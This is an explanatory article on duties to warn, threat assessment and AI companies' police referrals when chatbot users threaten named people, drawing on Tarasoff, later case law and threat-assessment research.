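# When a User Is Furious at a Named Person: Duties to Warn, Threat Assessment and Referral to Police

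## Three angry messages and the decisions they call for

People sometimes tell general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that they hate a particular person, or want to kill them. The person may be a former partner, a boss or a father. Several chatbot companies scan conversations for signs of planned violence, have staff read some of them, and report a small number to the police. There is no settled view on when they should contact the police. Lawyers and psychiatrists have debated a closely related question since 1976, when the Supreme Court of California held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Chatbot companies don't have patients, but they receive the same kind of information from far more people.

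Three invented messages mark out the range of cases. In each, an adult with an ordinary account is typing to a chatbot.

1. The outburst: "My manager Dana humiliated me again. I'm going to kill her."
2. The story: the user is drafting a short story, and a character in it says, "My manager Dana humiliated me again. I'm going to kill her."
3. The gun message: "My manager Dana humiliated me again. I'm going to kill her. She leaves by the back door at six, and I have my brother's gun."

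The three messages contain the same violent words and differ only in the surrounding facts, so software that matched words alone would treat them alike. The outburst contains only a grievance and a stated intention. The speaker in the story is fictional. The gun message adds a time, a place and a weapon within reach, and it shows that the user knows Dana's habits.

None of this establishes what the user intends. Someone drafting a thriller could send the gun message without mentioning the thriller, while someone planning a murder could present the plan as fiction. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) reports that Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, finds a real threat easier to judge in a chat than in a search query, because a conversation gives far more context than a search about bombs. He also notes that some threatening chats come from people writing fiction or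 indulging fantasies, and others from researchers who invent credible threats to see how a chatbot handles them.

The user's earlier messages also matter. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI notes that a message can seem harmless on its own while a pattern across a long conversation, or several conversations, looks worse. The same two sentences call for a different assessment if the user has sent them every Friday for a year, or has recently begun asking where Dana lives.

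### The user, Dana and the company

The user is angry and, as far as anyone knows, has done nothing. They may have chosen a chatbot because no friend or colleague would see the message. If the company misreads it, police may go to the home of someone who was venting.

Dana has agreed to no terms of service and does not know that the conversation exists. She has by far the most to lose if the threat is real. She also has a smaller, easily missed interest in who sees the conversation, because anyone who receives it also receives the user's account of her, which she gets no chance to correct. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) analyses such cases with contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that passing information on respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Describing a transfer means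 naming the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the condition on which it is passed on. In a chat, the user is the sender and usually a subject of the information, but the people the user writes about are subjects too. On this view, Dana has a stake in privacy as well as safety.

The chatbot writes the reply. The company stores the conversation, sets the rules for detection and decides whether to tell anyone outside the company about it. It also has its own interests in keeping users' trust and avoiding lawsuits.

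### The vocabulary

Confidentiality is a professional's duty not to disclose what a client tells them. Privilege is a related rule that lets the client keep those communications out of evidence in court.

A duty to warn is a legal or moral obligation to tell a threatened person, or the police, that someone has spoken of harming that person. A duty to protect is broader. It requires reasonable steps to prevent the harm, and warning is only one of them. The distinction matters because a warning may be useless or make things worse, and another step, such as arranging treatment, may be better. The California court framed the therapist's obligation as one of protection, which might mean warning the victim, notifying the police or taking some other step. *Back to the Past in California*, an article in a journal of psychiatry and law, likewise treats a warning as only one way of meeting the duty.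 The state's legislature has since dropped "warn" from the duty's name, making it a "duty to protect", and added that the new name changes nothing of substance (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Most US states now recognise some version of the duty, according to Fortune (2026).

An identifiable target is a person whom the speaker names, or whom a listener could work out from what the speaker said. The patient in *Tarasoff* named nobody, but his therapist could easily have worked out whom he meant. California's statute requires a "reasonably identifiable" victim. Any colleague of the user would know who Dana is, but a company that has only a first name and an email address may not, and might need the police or an employer to identify Dana. In the story, Dana may be invented, or the author may have used the name of a real boss.

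Venting is expressing anger, sometimes in violent words, without intending to act on it. The California judges assumed that patients voice threats in therapy and carry out few of them. A reader cannot tell venting from a real threat by the wording alone, so the outburst is in some ways harder to judge than the gun message.

An automated system flags a conversation when it detects signs of possible rule-breaking or danger. OpenAI's flagging tools include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and lists of blocked terms. In human review, company staff then read the flagged conversation and decide what to do. OpenAI's reviewers also look at the surrounding exchanges and the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case up for closer investigation.

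Referral means that a company reports a user's conversation to the police on its own initiative. Cheon and colleagues call this "proactive referral". They exclude cases where a company answers a warrant or an emergency request from the police, because there the suspicion began with the state. They also exclude reports that start from a public post or another user's tip.

### How a chatbot differs from a therapist and from a social network

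Unlike a therapist, a chatbot belongs to no profession and holds no licence that a board could take away. This has mattered in at least one court. In *United States v. Heppner*, an executive charged with securities fraud had used Claude to work through his legal position and wanted to keep the resulting documents out of evidence. Judge Jed Rakoff refused in February 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026), he reasoned that Claude is not an attorney, and that the user could not reasonably expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy reserves the right to disclose conversations to third parties, including government authorities. This is one trial judge's ruling about legal advice, but the argument from the missing licence would seem to work the same way against a user who treats a chatbot as a therapist.

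Gulf News' *Your ChatGPT therapy chats aren’t private, warns OpenAI CEO* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that young people in particular use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, and that the company could be required in a lawsuit to produce what they wrote. He called that "very screwed up". Although the law does not guarantee this privacy, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the "uniquely private" nature of these exchanges as the company's reason for not referring cases of self-harm to the police.

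Scholars draw opposite conclusions from the lack of professional confidentiality between an AI company and its users. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, argues that it makes a duty to protect easier to justify for the company than for a therapist, who has to break a professional promise to warn someone. Cheon and colleagues would let the company use conversations only to produce replies unless it can justify another use, because people confide in chatbots and the company has far more information and power than its users. Lior is right that a company breaks no professional promise by calling the police, but that removes only a legal obstacle. A user who confided in the belief that nobody would read the conversation still loses much the same thing as a patient whose therapist warns someone.

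The two cases differ at least as much in scale. As Lior notes, a therapist's duty is limited because a therapist can treat only so many patients. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, citing a report in The Wall Street Journal, states that OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police. That would be one referral a year for every 30 to 60 million weekly users. This ratio is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two figures probably date from different times and OpenAI has since loosened its criteria.

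At that scale, nobody at the company knows the user. A therapist who hears the outburst can ask what happened, listen to how the patient answers, and remember how the patient behaved in other bad weeks, while a company reviewer is reading messages from a stranger. Lior asks how reviewers could have the expertise to foresee violence when trained psychotherapists struggle to show that they have it. OpenAI says that mental health and behavioural experts help with its difficult cases, but they can help only after somebody has recognised a case as difficult.

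The company does have a word-for-word record of the chat, whereas a therapist's notes are a summary made by someone who was trying to help. Software can compare the log with the user's earlier conversations, which makes it easier to check the gun message against what came before it. But a sentence typed in a rage is also still there months later, when an investigator or a court can read it without seeing the mood the user was in.

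A social network stores and scans what its users write, too, but they write posts for other people to read. If the user had posted the gun message publicly, Dana might have seen it or a colleague might have reported it. Because a chatbot user writes for no other human reader, the company may be the only party able to help Dana, which strengthens the case for acting. Fortune explains that the therapist's duty rests on special knowledge of a serious threat together with the ability to do something about it. But the lack of an audience strengthens the case for privacy just as much, because the user did not threaten anyone face to face or publish anything.

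Email is closer to a chatbot conversation in that it is private and stored by a company. In the United States, police usually need a warrant to obtain its contents. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider volunteer them only in listed circumstances, including an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. But an email goes to a person, who can become alarmed and call for help. Cheon and colleagues leave unresolved whether the Act covers chatbots at all.

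### Seven decisions

A case like Dana's calls for seven decisions, ordered logically rather than chronologically. The chatbot replies within seconds, before any employee has seen the message or decided anything.

1. Is there a duty? A California therapist who heard the gun message from a patient would very likely have one, since the threat is serious and the victim identifiable. For companies, Cheon and colleagues read US law as permitting disclosure in an emergency without requiring it, while Lior thinks that courts could develop a narrow duty case by case. A moral duty may exist where the law imposes none.

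2. Is this danger? Somebody has to judge whether the user is venting or moving towards violence. The gun message offers facts to work with, such as the weapon and the knowledge of Dana's routine. The outburst offers almost none, and the sensible first step there is to find out more.

3. What should the chatbot reply? A flat refusal may leave the user angrier and alone. Warm agreement that Dana deserves it could be worse. The author of the story mostly wants help with a scene.

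4. Should the system flag the conversation? If it flags all three messages, staff will read a great deal of fiction and a great many bad days at work. If it flags only messages with a weapon or a time in them, a careful planner can leave those out.

5. Should the company refer the user to the police? Both answers have had consequences. OpenAI suspended an account in June 2025 over talk of gun violence and told no police force, and in February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In September 2026 the authorities in Florida arrested a woman on a written-threats charge after Anthropic reported what she had written to Claude about attacking a sheriff's office. Where a user threatens to kill Dana and then himself, the threat to Dana keeps the question of referral open, whatever the company's policy on suicide.

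6. Whom should the company tell, and how much? California's statute protects a therapist who makes reasonable efforts to reach both the victim and the police. Cheon and colleagues distinguish two routes by which AI companies pass on a warning unasked. One leads to the police or another government agency, the other to a guardian, a contact whom the user has chosen or a crisis service. Neither leads to Dana, who will hear of the threat only if somebody further along decides to tell her.

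7. What follows? The user may lose the account, answer the door to an officer, face a charge, or hear nothing at all. Once the conversation reaches prosecutors, its purpose has shifted from preventing harm to punishing it, and Cheon and colleagues would require a fresh justification for that step. Dana, if she has learned of the message by then, has to decide whether she can go on working with the person who wrote it.

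## What a therapist must do when a patient threatens someone

The first of those decisions is whether anyone owes Dana a duty at all, and the law on this is most developed for therapists. It grew out of the case of a Berkeley student who told his psychologist that he was going to kill a woman and killed her two months later.

### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

Prosenjit Poddar came from Bengal to the University of California in 1967 as a graduate student. The Supreme Court of California gives the background in *People v. Poddar* (1974), its decision in his criminal appeal. He met Tatiana Tarasoff at folk dancing classes in the autumn of 1968, and on New Year's Eve she kissed him. He took this as the start of a serious relationship, but she told him she was involved with other men and was not interested. He neglected his studies and his health, often wept, and taped some of their conversations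 to try to find out why she did not love him. In the summer of 1969, while she was in South America, he began to improve, and a friend persuaded him to get psychological help.

Tarasoff's parents later sued the university, its therapists and the campus police, alleging that in August 1969 Poddar told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university hospital, that he would kill a girl when she came home from Brazil. Moore decided that Poddar should be committed for observation, two psychiatrists agreed, and Moore wrote to the campus police for help. Officers took Poddar into custody but thought him "quite rational" and let him go when he said he would try to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter, told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and ordered that nobody pursue the commitment. No one told Tarasoff or her parents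 about the threat.

On 27 October Poddar went to Tarasoff's home, and her mother told him to leave. He returned with a pellet gun and a kitchen knife and found Tarasoff alone. He shot her when she screamed, chased her out of the house and stabbed her to death. Then he called the police. A jury convicted him of second-degree murder, but the state's supreme court reversed the conviction because the trial judge had not fully explained to the jurors how his mental illness bore on the charge.

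The two sets of court papers give different dates for Moore's contact with the police. According to the parents' complaint, he contacted them in August, which would have left about two months to warn someone. According to the criminal appeal, he wrote to them in October, after Tarasoff had come home and Poddar had stopped attending therapy. The judges in the civil case did not have to choose between these versions, because they were deciding only whether the parents would have a valid claim if their allegations were true. They never found that any therapist had been negligent.

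### From a duty to warn to a duty to protect

In December 1974 the Supreme Court of California revived the parents' case, which a lower court had dismissed. It held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a warning is essential to avert danger from a patient has a duty to give one. The judges relied mainly on the relationship between therapist and patient. They added that the "bungled attempt to confine" Poddar might have put him off further therapy, in which case the therapists had helped to create the danger.

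The court then reheard the case and, in July 1976, replaced that opinion with one that dropped the argument about the bungled confinement. This second ruling is the one people now call *Tarasoff*. It says that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, and that a warning is only one way to do so.

The change did not protect these therapists from the lawsuit, even though they had told the police and Moore had tried to have Poddar confined. State law gave public employees immunity for decisions about confinement, so the parents could not sue over the failure to hold him. But the parents could still argue that the therapists knew Poddar was free and dangerous, and had warned neither Tarasoff nor anyone likely to tell her.

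The majority had to find an exception to the old common-law rule that nobody has a duty to control another person's conduct or to warn those it endangers. Courts make one for anyone with a special relationship to either the dangerous person or the victim. Moore had no relationship with Tarasoff, but he had one with Poddar, and the Supreme Court of California held that this was enough. It compared him to a doctor who fails to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. It also cited a federal case in which the Veterans Administration sent a mental patient to work on a farm without telling the farmer about the patient's past. The patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her, and the federal court held the agency liable.

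The judges called foreseeability the most important consideration in deciding whether a duty exists. They left open whether foreseeable harm could create a duty without a special relationship.

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies told the court that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and are wrong more often than right. The majority replied that therapists need only exercise the ordinary skill of their profession, and that a wrong prediction does not by itself prove negligence. In any case, the parents alleged that these therapists had predicted the killing correctly. The same court had recently required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could commit someone as a mentally disordered sex offender, but the majority distinguished warnings from confinement because a warning does not deprive anyone of liberty. The majority accepted that some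 warnings would be unnecessary, but thought this reasonable given the lives that other warnings might save.

Therapists still owed their patients confidentiality. California's legislature had already removed the legal privilege from a patient's statements where disclosure was necessary to prevent danger, and the majority took this as a sign of how lawmakers balanced confidentiality against public safety. It summed up its own view in a line lawyers still quote: "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Just before that line, the majority said that therapists should not routinely reveal threats. They should disclose only what is necessary to avert danger to others, and do so discreetly, preserving as much of the patient's privacy as they can.

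### The dissents

Justice Clark thought the ruling would increase violence overall and get people killed. He expected some potentially violent people to avoid treatment if they knew a therapist might report them. Others would come but hide the thoughts that most needed treating, and a patient whose therapist gave a warning would lose the trust on which therapy depends. Because far more patients make threats than carry them out, most of the patients harmed this way would never have hurt anyone. Therapists afraid of lawsuits would commit more patients to hospital. Clark also argued that the legislature had already settled the matter in favour of confidentiality.

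He cited 989 patients as evidence that psychiatrists overpredict danger. Psychiatrists had judged them too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals, but a court decision forced the authorities to transfer them there anyway. Within a year, only seven had been sent back for dangerous acts or threats. The figure is striking, but more than half of the patients had stayed on voluntarily, so it shows how they behaved mainly under care. His evidence on candour was weaker because it came from a survey, and people do not always behave as they say they would. Five of every seven respondents said they would be less open with a psychiatrist who did not assure them of confidentiality.

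The majority had little evidence either. It called the predicted harm speculative and noted that an earlier ruling against absolute confidentiality did not seem to have hurt psychotherapy in the state. Researchers did not compare homicide rates in states with and without such a duty until later.

Justice Mosk took a position between the two. He agreed that a therapist who actually predicts violence should have to act, although he doubted that these therapists had needed to do more than tell the police. He objected to holding therapists liable for dangers they *should* have predicted but did not. He argued that if the profession cannot predict violence, it has no standard for judging a therapist who failed to, and that the majority's rule led into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

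### California's statute, element by element

In 1985 California's legislature took up a bill that moved the law some way towards Mosk's position. The bill became section 43.92 of the Civil Code, which shields a psychotherapist from liability for failing to predict a patient's violence or protect someone from it, unless the patient has communicated to the therapist "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims".

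A plaintiff has to prove each part of the exception. Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 503A. Psychotherapist’s Duty to Protect Intended Victim From Patient’s Threat* (2025), the state's model jury instruction, first requires proof that the defendant was a psychotherapist and that the person who made the threat was the defendant's patient. This requirement can exclude people who know a great deal about the danger. The campus police had held Poddar in custody and knew why Moore wanted him confined, but the *Tarasoff* judges found that they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff, and so no duty to warn her.

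The patient must also have made a serious threat of physical violence. In *Barry v. Turek*, a California case summarised by Lexplug, the court held that a patient's conduct, which was physical and inappropriate but not violent, did not amount to such a threat. Whether a threat is serious is more open to argument. The leading decision on this is the California Courts of Appeal's *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), under which the duty arises once what the therapist has heard persuades them that there is a serious risk of the patient killing or badly injuring someone. Violent words are therefore not enough if the therapist, knowing the patient, does not believe them.

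Section 43.92 does not require a threat to be imminent. Cheon and colleagues point out that a separate California rule on when therapists *may* disclose what a patient said does require a serious and imminent threat. It seems that a therapist whose patient announces a killing for next spring could have a duty to protect the victim but a less clear right to tell anyone.

The threat also has to reach the therapist. *Ewing* concerned whether it must come directly from the patient. David Goldstein, a marriage and family therapist, was treating Geno Colello, a former Los Angeles police officer who was in despair because his ex-girlfriend was seeing someone else. In June 2001 Colello told his father that he was thinking of harming the new boyfriend, and the father told Goldstein. Goldstein arranged for Colello to enter hospital that evening. The hospital's psychiatrist discharged him the next day,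 despite Goldstein's pleas to keep him over the weekend. The day after that, Colello killed the boyfriend, Keith Ewing, and then himself.

The trial judge held that Goldstein was immune because the patient himself had not communicated the threat to him. The appeal judges disagreed, holding that a threat counts as a communication from the patient if a relative passes it on to help with the patient's treatment. They did not find Goldstein liable. They left a trial to decide whether he had believed that Colello was a danger only to himself. Their reading is sensible, since Goldstein had found the father credible enough to put Colello in hospital. But someone must still have communicated a threat to the therapist. In *Calderon v. Glick*, as summarized by Lexplug, the trial court dismissed a failure-to-warn claim because nobody had communicated any threat.

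The fourth element is a victim whom the therapist can identify. Poddar gave no name, but the *Tarasoff* judges thought that a therapist might sometimes need only "a moment's reflection" to work out who was meant. They did not expect therapists to interrogate patients or investigate in every case. The Supreme Court of California's decision in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) shows the limit of this requirement. A juvenile offender in county custody had said that, if released, he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, but he did not say which one. The county sent him home to his mother on temporary leave without warning anyone, and within a day he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away.

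The defendant was a county rather than a therapist, but the judges relied on *Tarasoff* and found no duty to warn. They reasoned that a warning works when it alerts a particular person to a particular danger, and that people would stop paying attention if they were warned about every released offender who had made a general threat. The police had no duty to act on a warning, and the judges doubted that the mother would tell the neighbours.

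Justice Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. He argued that his colleagues had confused the existence of a duty with one way of meeting it. If nobody can identify the victim, a personal warning is impossible, but reasonable care may still require something else. Here the county could have warned the mother, who might then have watched her son. His seems the better reading of a duty to *protect*. The majority answered that it was conjecture to suppose the mother could have prevented the killing, but that bears more on whether a warning would have worked in this case than on whether anyone owed it.

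The Supreme Court of Washington went further in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016). A psychiatrist had treated Jan DeMeerleer as an outpatient for years. DeMeerleer sometimes spoke of suicide and of killing people, but he never named his former fiancée or her children as targets. In 2010 he killed her and one of her sons, and then himself. The court held that the psychiatrist's duty extended to the patient's foreseeable victims, whether or not the patient had threatened them. This protects people whom California's rule leaves out, but it also brings back much of the problem that worried Mosk, because the therapist has to work out whether the patient is dangerous and to whom.

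The last element is an attempt to reach both the victim and the police. Section 43.92 would not protect a therapist who called only the police, which is roughly what Moore did.

It is less certain whether other steps can satisfy the duty. *Back to the Past in California* says the legislature originally meant them to. Yet in a companion case about the same killing, *Ewing v Northridge* (2004), the judges wrote that the therapist "must take reasonable steps to warn the victim and a law enforcement agency". The appeal judges in Goldstein's case imagined a therapist who hears from a patient's father that the patient will shoot Ewing at three the next afternoon, and who puts the patient in hospital but tells neither Ewing nor the police. They could not accept that the therapist would be immune merely because the news came from the father. In *SB 1134 (Yee)* (2012), the California legislature took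 "warn" out of the duty's name and told courts to keep interpreting the section as they had before 2013, which leaves room for both readings. A cautious therapist in California therefore tells both the victim and the police, whatever other steps they take.

After the same kind of threat, a licensed psychotherapist must also report the patient's identity to local police within 24 hours, according to *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence*, guidance from CAMFT, the state's association of marriage and family therapists. The rule is meant to keep guns away from the patient, who temporarily loses the right to possess them.

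### Other states, and Canada

A therapist's obligations depend heavily on where the therapist practises. Some states, like California, require the therapist to act once a threat meets the legal criteria. Others permit therapists to break confidentiality but do not allow lawsuits against those who stay silent. In a few, neither the legislature nor the highest court has settled the question. Published counts of the states in each group differ, partly because a state's duty can come from a statute, from its courts, or from both on different terms. Washington's statute, for example, refers to an actual threat against an identifiable victim, but the court in *Volk* held that the statute did not govern the outpatient treatment in that case.

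Texas has a permissive rule. In *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), a hospital patient had told his psychiatrist that he felt like killing his stepfather but had decided not to. The hospital discharged him, and within a month he shot his stepfather dead. The Supreme Court of Texas refused to recognise a duty to warn. State law allowed the psychiatrist to tell medical staff or the police about a probable danger, but it did not require her to, and it contained no equivalent permission to tell the stepfather. The judges were unwilling to expose therapists to a lawsuit whether they spoke or stayed silent, a dilemma Clark had complained of in California.

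Canada's leading case concerns a lawyer's confidentiality. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a defence lawyer had asked a psychiatrist to examine a man charged with a violent sexual assault. The man described a plan to kidnap, rape and kill prostitutes in a particular part of Vancouver. The psychiatrist learned that the court sentencing the man would not hear about this, and sought permission to disclose it. The Supreme Court of Canada held that even the privilege between lawyer and client, which it guards very closely, can give way to public safety. A judge should consider three things:

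- clarity: whether there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group;
- seriousness: whether the victim is at risk of serious injury or death;
- imminence: whether the threat creates a sense of urgency, even if the attack might be some time away.

These factors determine when someone *may* disclose, but the court did not create a general duty to warn. The test is still broader than California's in one respect, because the court treated prostitutes in one district as an identifiable group. In *Thompson* the judges did not treat the young children of one neighbourhood as such a group, although they accepted that a small group might qualify if someone could effectively warn it.

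### What clinicians do short of warning

Most patients who say something violent never come close to triggering these rules. A therapist usually begins by asking what happened, whether the patient meant what they said, whether there is a plan, and whether the patient can get a weapon. If the answers are worrying but fall short of a serious threat, the therapist can see the patient more often and call between sessions. With the patient's agreement, a relative can take away a gun or stay in the house for a few days. A psychiatrist can review the patient's medication. If the danger grows, the patient can enter hospital voluntarily, or a clinician can start involuntary commitment.

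Goldstein did several of these things in two days. He telephoned Colello on both days, asked about suicide, got permission to speak to his father and arranged the hospital bed. These steps kept treatment going without exposing Colello's confidences to a stranger. But they depended on Colello agreeing to go into hospital and on the hospital keeping him there. When the hospital released him, Ewing did not know he was at risk.

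Confining a patient may also be harsher than giving a warning. In reply to the suggestion that therapists should commit dangerous patients instead of warning victims, the *Tarasoff* majority said that a warning usually intrudes far less on the patient's privacy. That is surely right for a patient who would agree to neither, but a patient who enters hospital willingly may well prefer it to having the therapist telephone the person they threatened.

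### The three messages in a consulting room

Suppose a patient in California says the outburst aloud to a therapist. The patient has communicated a threat and Dana is easy to identify, so the therapist's duty depends on whether the threat is serious. The therapist has the rest of the hour to find out. If the patient laughs, says that of course they would never touch her and starts talking about finding another job, the therapist will probably conclude that this was venting, and no duty arises. But if the patient goes quiet and starts describing Dana's route home, the therapist will probably judge the threat serious and have a duty to act.

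A patient who reads out the short story has not threatened anyone, because the threat is a character's. A therapist who has no reason to think otherwise has no duty to Dana. If the patient's real manager is called Dana, the therapist would be wise to ask about her, which might be useful therapy in any case.

The gun message very probably meets every element. The patient has named a victim, a time, a place and a weapon, so the therapist should try to reach both Dana and the police unless something in the conversation shows that the patient does not mean it. The therapist must also make the 24-hour report. Asking the brother to lock up his gun would be sensible, but it would not give the therapist the protection of section 43.92. In Texas, the same therapist could call the police but would not have to, and would have no clear permission to call Dana. Under the Canadian test, the risk is clear,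 serious and urgent enough to justify disclosure.

A patient might instead say, "I hate Dana. I lie awake thinking about what she did to me, and I'd be glad if she dropped dead." The anger may be deeper than in any of the three messages, but the patient has not threatened to do anything, so section 43.92 protects a therapist who keeps the remark private. Washington's broader rule would require the therapist to consider the patient's history as well as the words, and a past assault or an earlier plan to kill someone could make Dana a foreseeable victim. The duty would then come from that evidence of danger, because hatred of a manager is common and a poor predictor of who will act on it.

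## How threat assessors tell anger from danger

Anyone protecting a particular person therefore needs better signs of danger than hatred. In threat assessment, an investigator looks for those signs in facts and behaviour to judge whether someone is moving towards violence. The US Secret Service developed much of the method to protect presidents, and police forces, schools and employers have since adapted it.

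### How common violent thoughts are

In two studies reported in 1993, the psychologists Doug Kenrick and Virgil Sheets asked 760 undergraduates about the last time they had thought of killing someone. According to *Do Humans Have Evolved Homicide Mechanisms?* (2023), 79% of the men and 58% of the women described at least one such fantasy. The researchers also asked who the imagined victim was, how the student pictured the killing and what had triggered the thought. Their list of possible triggers included public humiliation, and the user in the three messages complains of humiliation.

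Students don't represent everyone, and people may differ on whether a passing image counts as a fantasy. But even if the true figures were half as high, violent thoughts would be far too common to identify the few people who act on them. David Buss, a psychologist at the University of Texas, later collected homicidal fantasies from 5,000 people, 375 of them murderers. UT Austin's *Human nature, mating motives may lead to murder, book theorizes* (2005) reports that he found men and women differed more in what triggered these fantasies than in whether they had them. Of the men who had thought about killing their partners, 54% had the thought because the woman ended the relationship.

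Telling someone about the thought goes a step further than having it, and research on threats can seem contradictory about how much that step matters.

### Making a threat and posing one

*Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995), a guide for American police, distinguishes *making* a threat from *posing* one. Many people who make threats are venting and pose no danger, while some dangerous people never threaten anyone. The guide opens with the case of John Salvi, who in April 1993 told the leader of an anti-abortion prayer meeting that the man who had recently shot an abortion doctor was a hero. Salvi was so enraged that she alerted a police officer, although he had not said he would do anything himself. Prosecutors later charged him with opening fire at two clinics in December 1994, killing two people and wounding five.

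Fein and Vossekuil also ran the Secret Service's Exceptional Case Study Project, which they described in *Assassination in the United States* (1999). They examined all 83 people they could identify who had attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. Vossekuil, Borum and colleagues report in *Preventing Targeted Violence Against Judicial Officials and Courts* that fewer than a tenth of the 83 had made a direct threat to the target or the police beforehand. But two-thirds had told relatives, friends or colleagues that they were considering an attack, or had written about it in a journal.

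Telling a third party in this way is called leakage, and a message to a chatbot is more like leakage than like a threatening letter. That does not make such a message a strong sign of danger, because the project studied only people who attacked or nearly did. It cannot show how many others said similar things and never came close to attacking.

Warren, Mullen and colleagues (2007), in *Threats to kill*, started instead with people who had made threats. They took everyone convicted of threatening to kill in the criminal courts of Victoria, Australia, in 1993 and 1994, traced 613 of the 668, and checked police records ten years later. By then 44% had a conviction for a further violent offence. Nineteen people, or 3%, had killed someone, which Warren and colleagues put at more than 100 times the rate expected by chance. Another sixteen had killed themselves.

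Attackers rarely threaten their targets, yet people who make threats are often violent later. Both can be true because the first finding is a share of all attackers, while the second is a share of all people who make threats. Similarly, racing drivers run a high risk of dying in a car crash, but they make up very few of the people who die in one.

The two studies also looked at different threats and outcomes. The Secret Service cases involved public figures. Where police had recorded the victim, most of the Victorian offenders had threatened someone they knew, and the law there required the threat to have frightened the victim. In 60% of the Victorian cases, the threat was a minor part of a more serious set of offences. Where the threat was the main or only offence and the offender did not go to prison, the rate of later violent convictions was lower, at 33%, but 2.4% of this group later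 killed someone.

Much of the later violence was against other people. Only 85 of the 613 offended again against the person they had threatened, and some of those offences were stalking or further threats. Five, or under 1% in ten years, killed that person. That figure is more relevant to Dana than the 44%, although it would still be a frightening risk to live with.

Neither figure applies directly to someone typing in private. The Victorian study included only people convicted in court after a victim had complained and police had laid charges. *No Idle Threat* (2019), a study of 236 Australians in psychiatric care, shows how much such selection can affect a figure. It describes most threats as harmless expressions of emotion, yet 55% of the threats in its sample led to violence. The researchers found their cases in incident reports, and staff are presumably more likely to report threats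 that worry them.

### What an assessor asks

An assessor starts with what the person said, word for word if possible, and asks whom they told and what prompted it. "I'll kill her if she fires me" states a condition that the employer may soon meet, whereas "I could have killed her" describes a feeling that may have passed.

The assessor next asks what wrong the person thinks they have suffered and how much of their life this grievance now occupies. One example of possible trouble from Fein and colleagues is a report from co-workers that a man "seems obsessed with getting even". A persistent preoccupation like that is called fixation, and it is more worrying than anger that flares up on bad days and fades.

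An assessor also asks whether the person has settled on a target and how well they know the target's home, work and daily movements. The assessor considers the target's own situation too. If Dana is already afraid of the user, she may know something the assessor doesn't. An attack also becomes harder if she can change her routine or get protection.

Assessors often learn more from a person's means and planning than from their words. They check whether the person has bought, borrowed or practised with a weapon, followed the target, or turned up where the target was likely to be. Fein and colleagues call these attack-related behaviours. They deserve extra weight because they take effort that someone who is only venting has little reason to make.

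Past violence, including suicide attempts, also raises concern, but a clean record is only limited evidence that someone is safe. In the Victorian study, offenders with earlier convictions were *less* likely to commit later violence than those without. This result is surprising and would need to be replicated before anyone treated a clean record as a danger sign. It is consistent with the Secret Service cases, in which few attackers had ever been arrested for a violent crime.

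A recent loss, especially of a job, a relationship or status, can turn an old grievance into a crisis. Assessors look for signs that the person no longer expects to have a future, such as making a will, giving possessions away or saying that prison doesn't matter. Finally, they consider what holds the person back. Someone with a child to look after or a new job to start has reasons to let the matter go, but the threat of punishment may not restrain someone who is ready to die.

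The assessor uses these answers to judge whether the person is moving towards or away from an attack, and what might change that, not to calculate a score. Throughout, the assessor checks the person's account against records and what family, colleagues and neighbours say. An interview often helps, but Fein and colleagues warn that it can backfire. For example, a suicidal man who is stalking a former partner may decide that he has to act before the police stop him.

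Assessors avoid working from a profile of the typical attacker. Vossekuil and colleagues illustrate why with the case of Sara Jane Moore, who shot at President Ford in 1975. The accepted profile of an assassin at the time was a slight, unemployed, foreign-born man between 20 and 40, but Moore was an American accountant in her mid-forties with a son.

### Warning behaviours and school threats

The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy and his colleagues organised many of these signs into eight warning behaviours, which are patterns of change that suggest growing risk:

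- pathway: researching, planning or preparing an attack;
- fixation: a growing preoccupation with a person or cause, usually while work and relationships suffer;
- identification: adopting the self-image of a warrior, or admiring earlier attackers;
- novel aggression: a first act of violence, unrelated to the target, that tests whether the person can do it;
- energy burst: a sudden increase in activity connected with the target;
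- leakage: telling a third party of an intention to do harm;
- last resort: signs that the person sees no alternative to violence and no time to wait;
- directly communicated threat: a threat to the target or the police.

Most of the evidence for the list comes from studying attackers after the fact, so it is better at showing what to look for than how often a given sign leads to violence. Rumpf et al. (2024), in *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, count behaviour as leaking only if a third party who might disapprove could notice it early enough to intervene. A chat message that nobody reviews hardly meets that standard.

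Schools have to make the same judgement about children, who often say violent things. Dewey Cornell, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, based his school guidelines on a distinction between transient and substantive threats. A transient threat is a joke or a burst of anger that the student can resolve by explaining and apologising. A substantive threat expresses a continuing intention to hurt someone. Staff look for a specific plan, repetition, accomplices or a weapon. If they cannot tell which kind of threat it is, they treat it as substantive and take steps to protect the intended victim.

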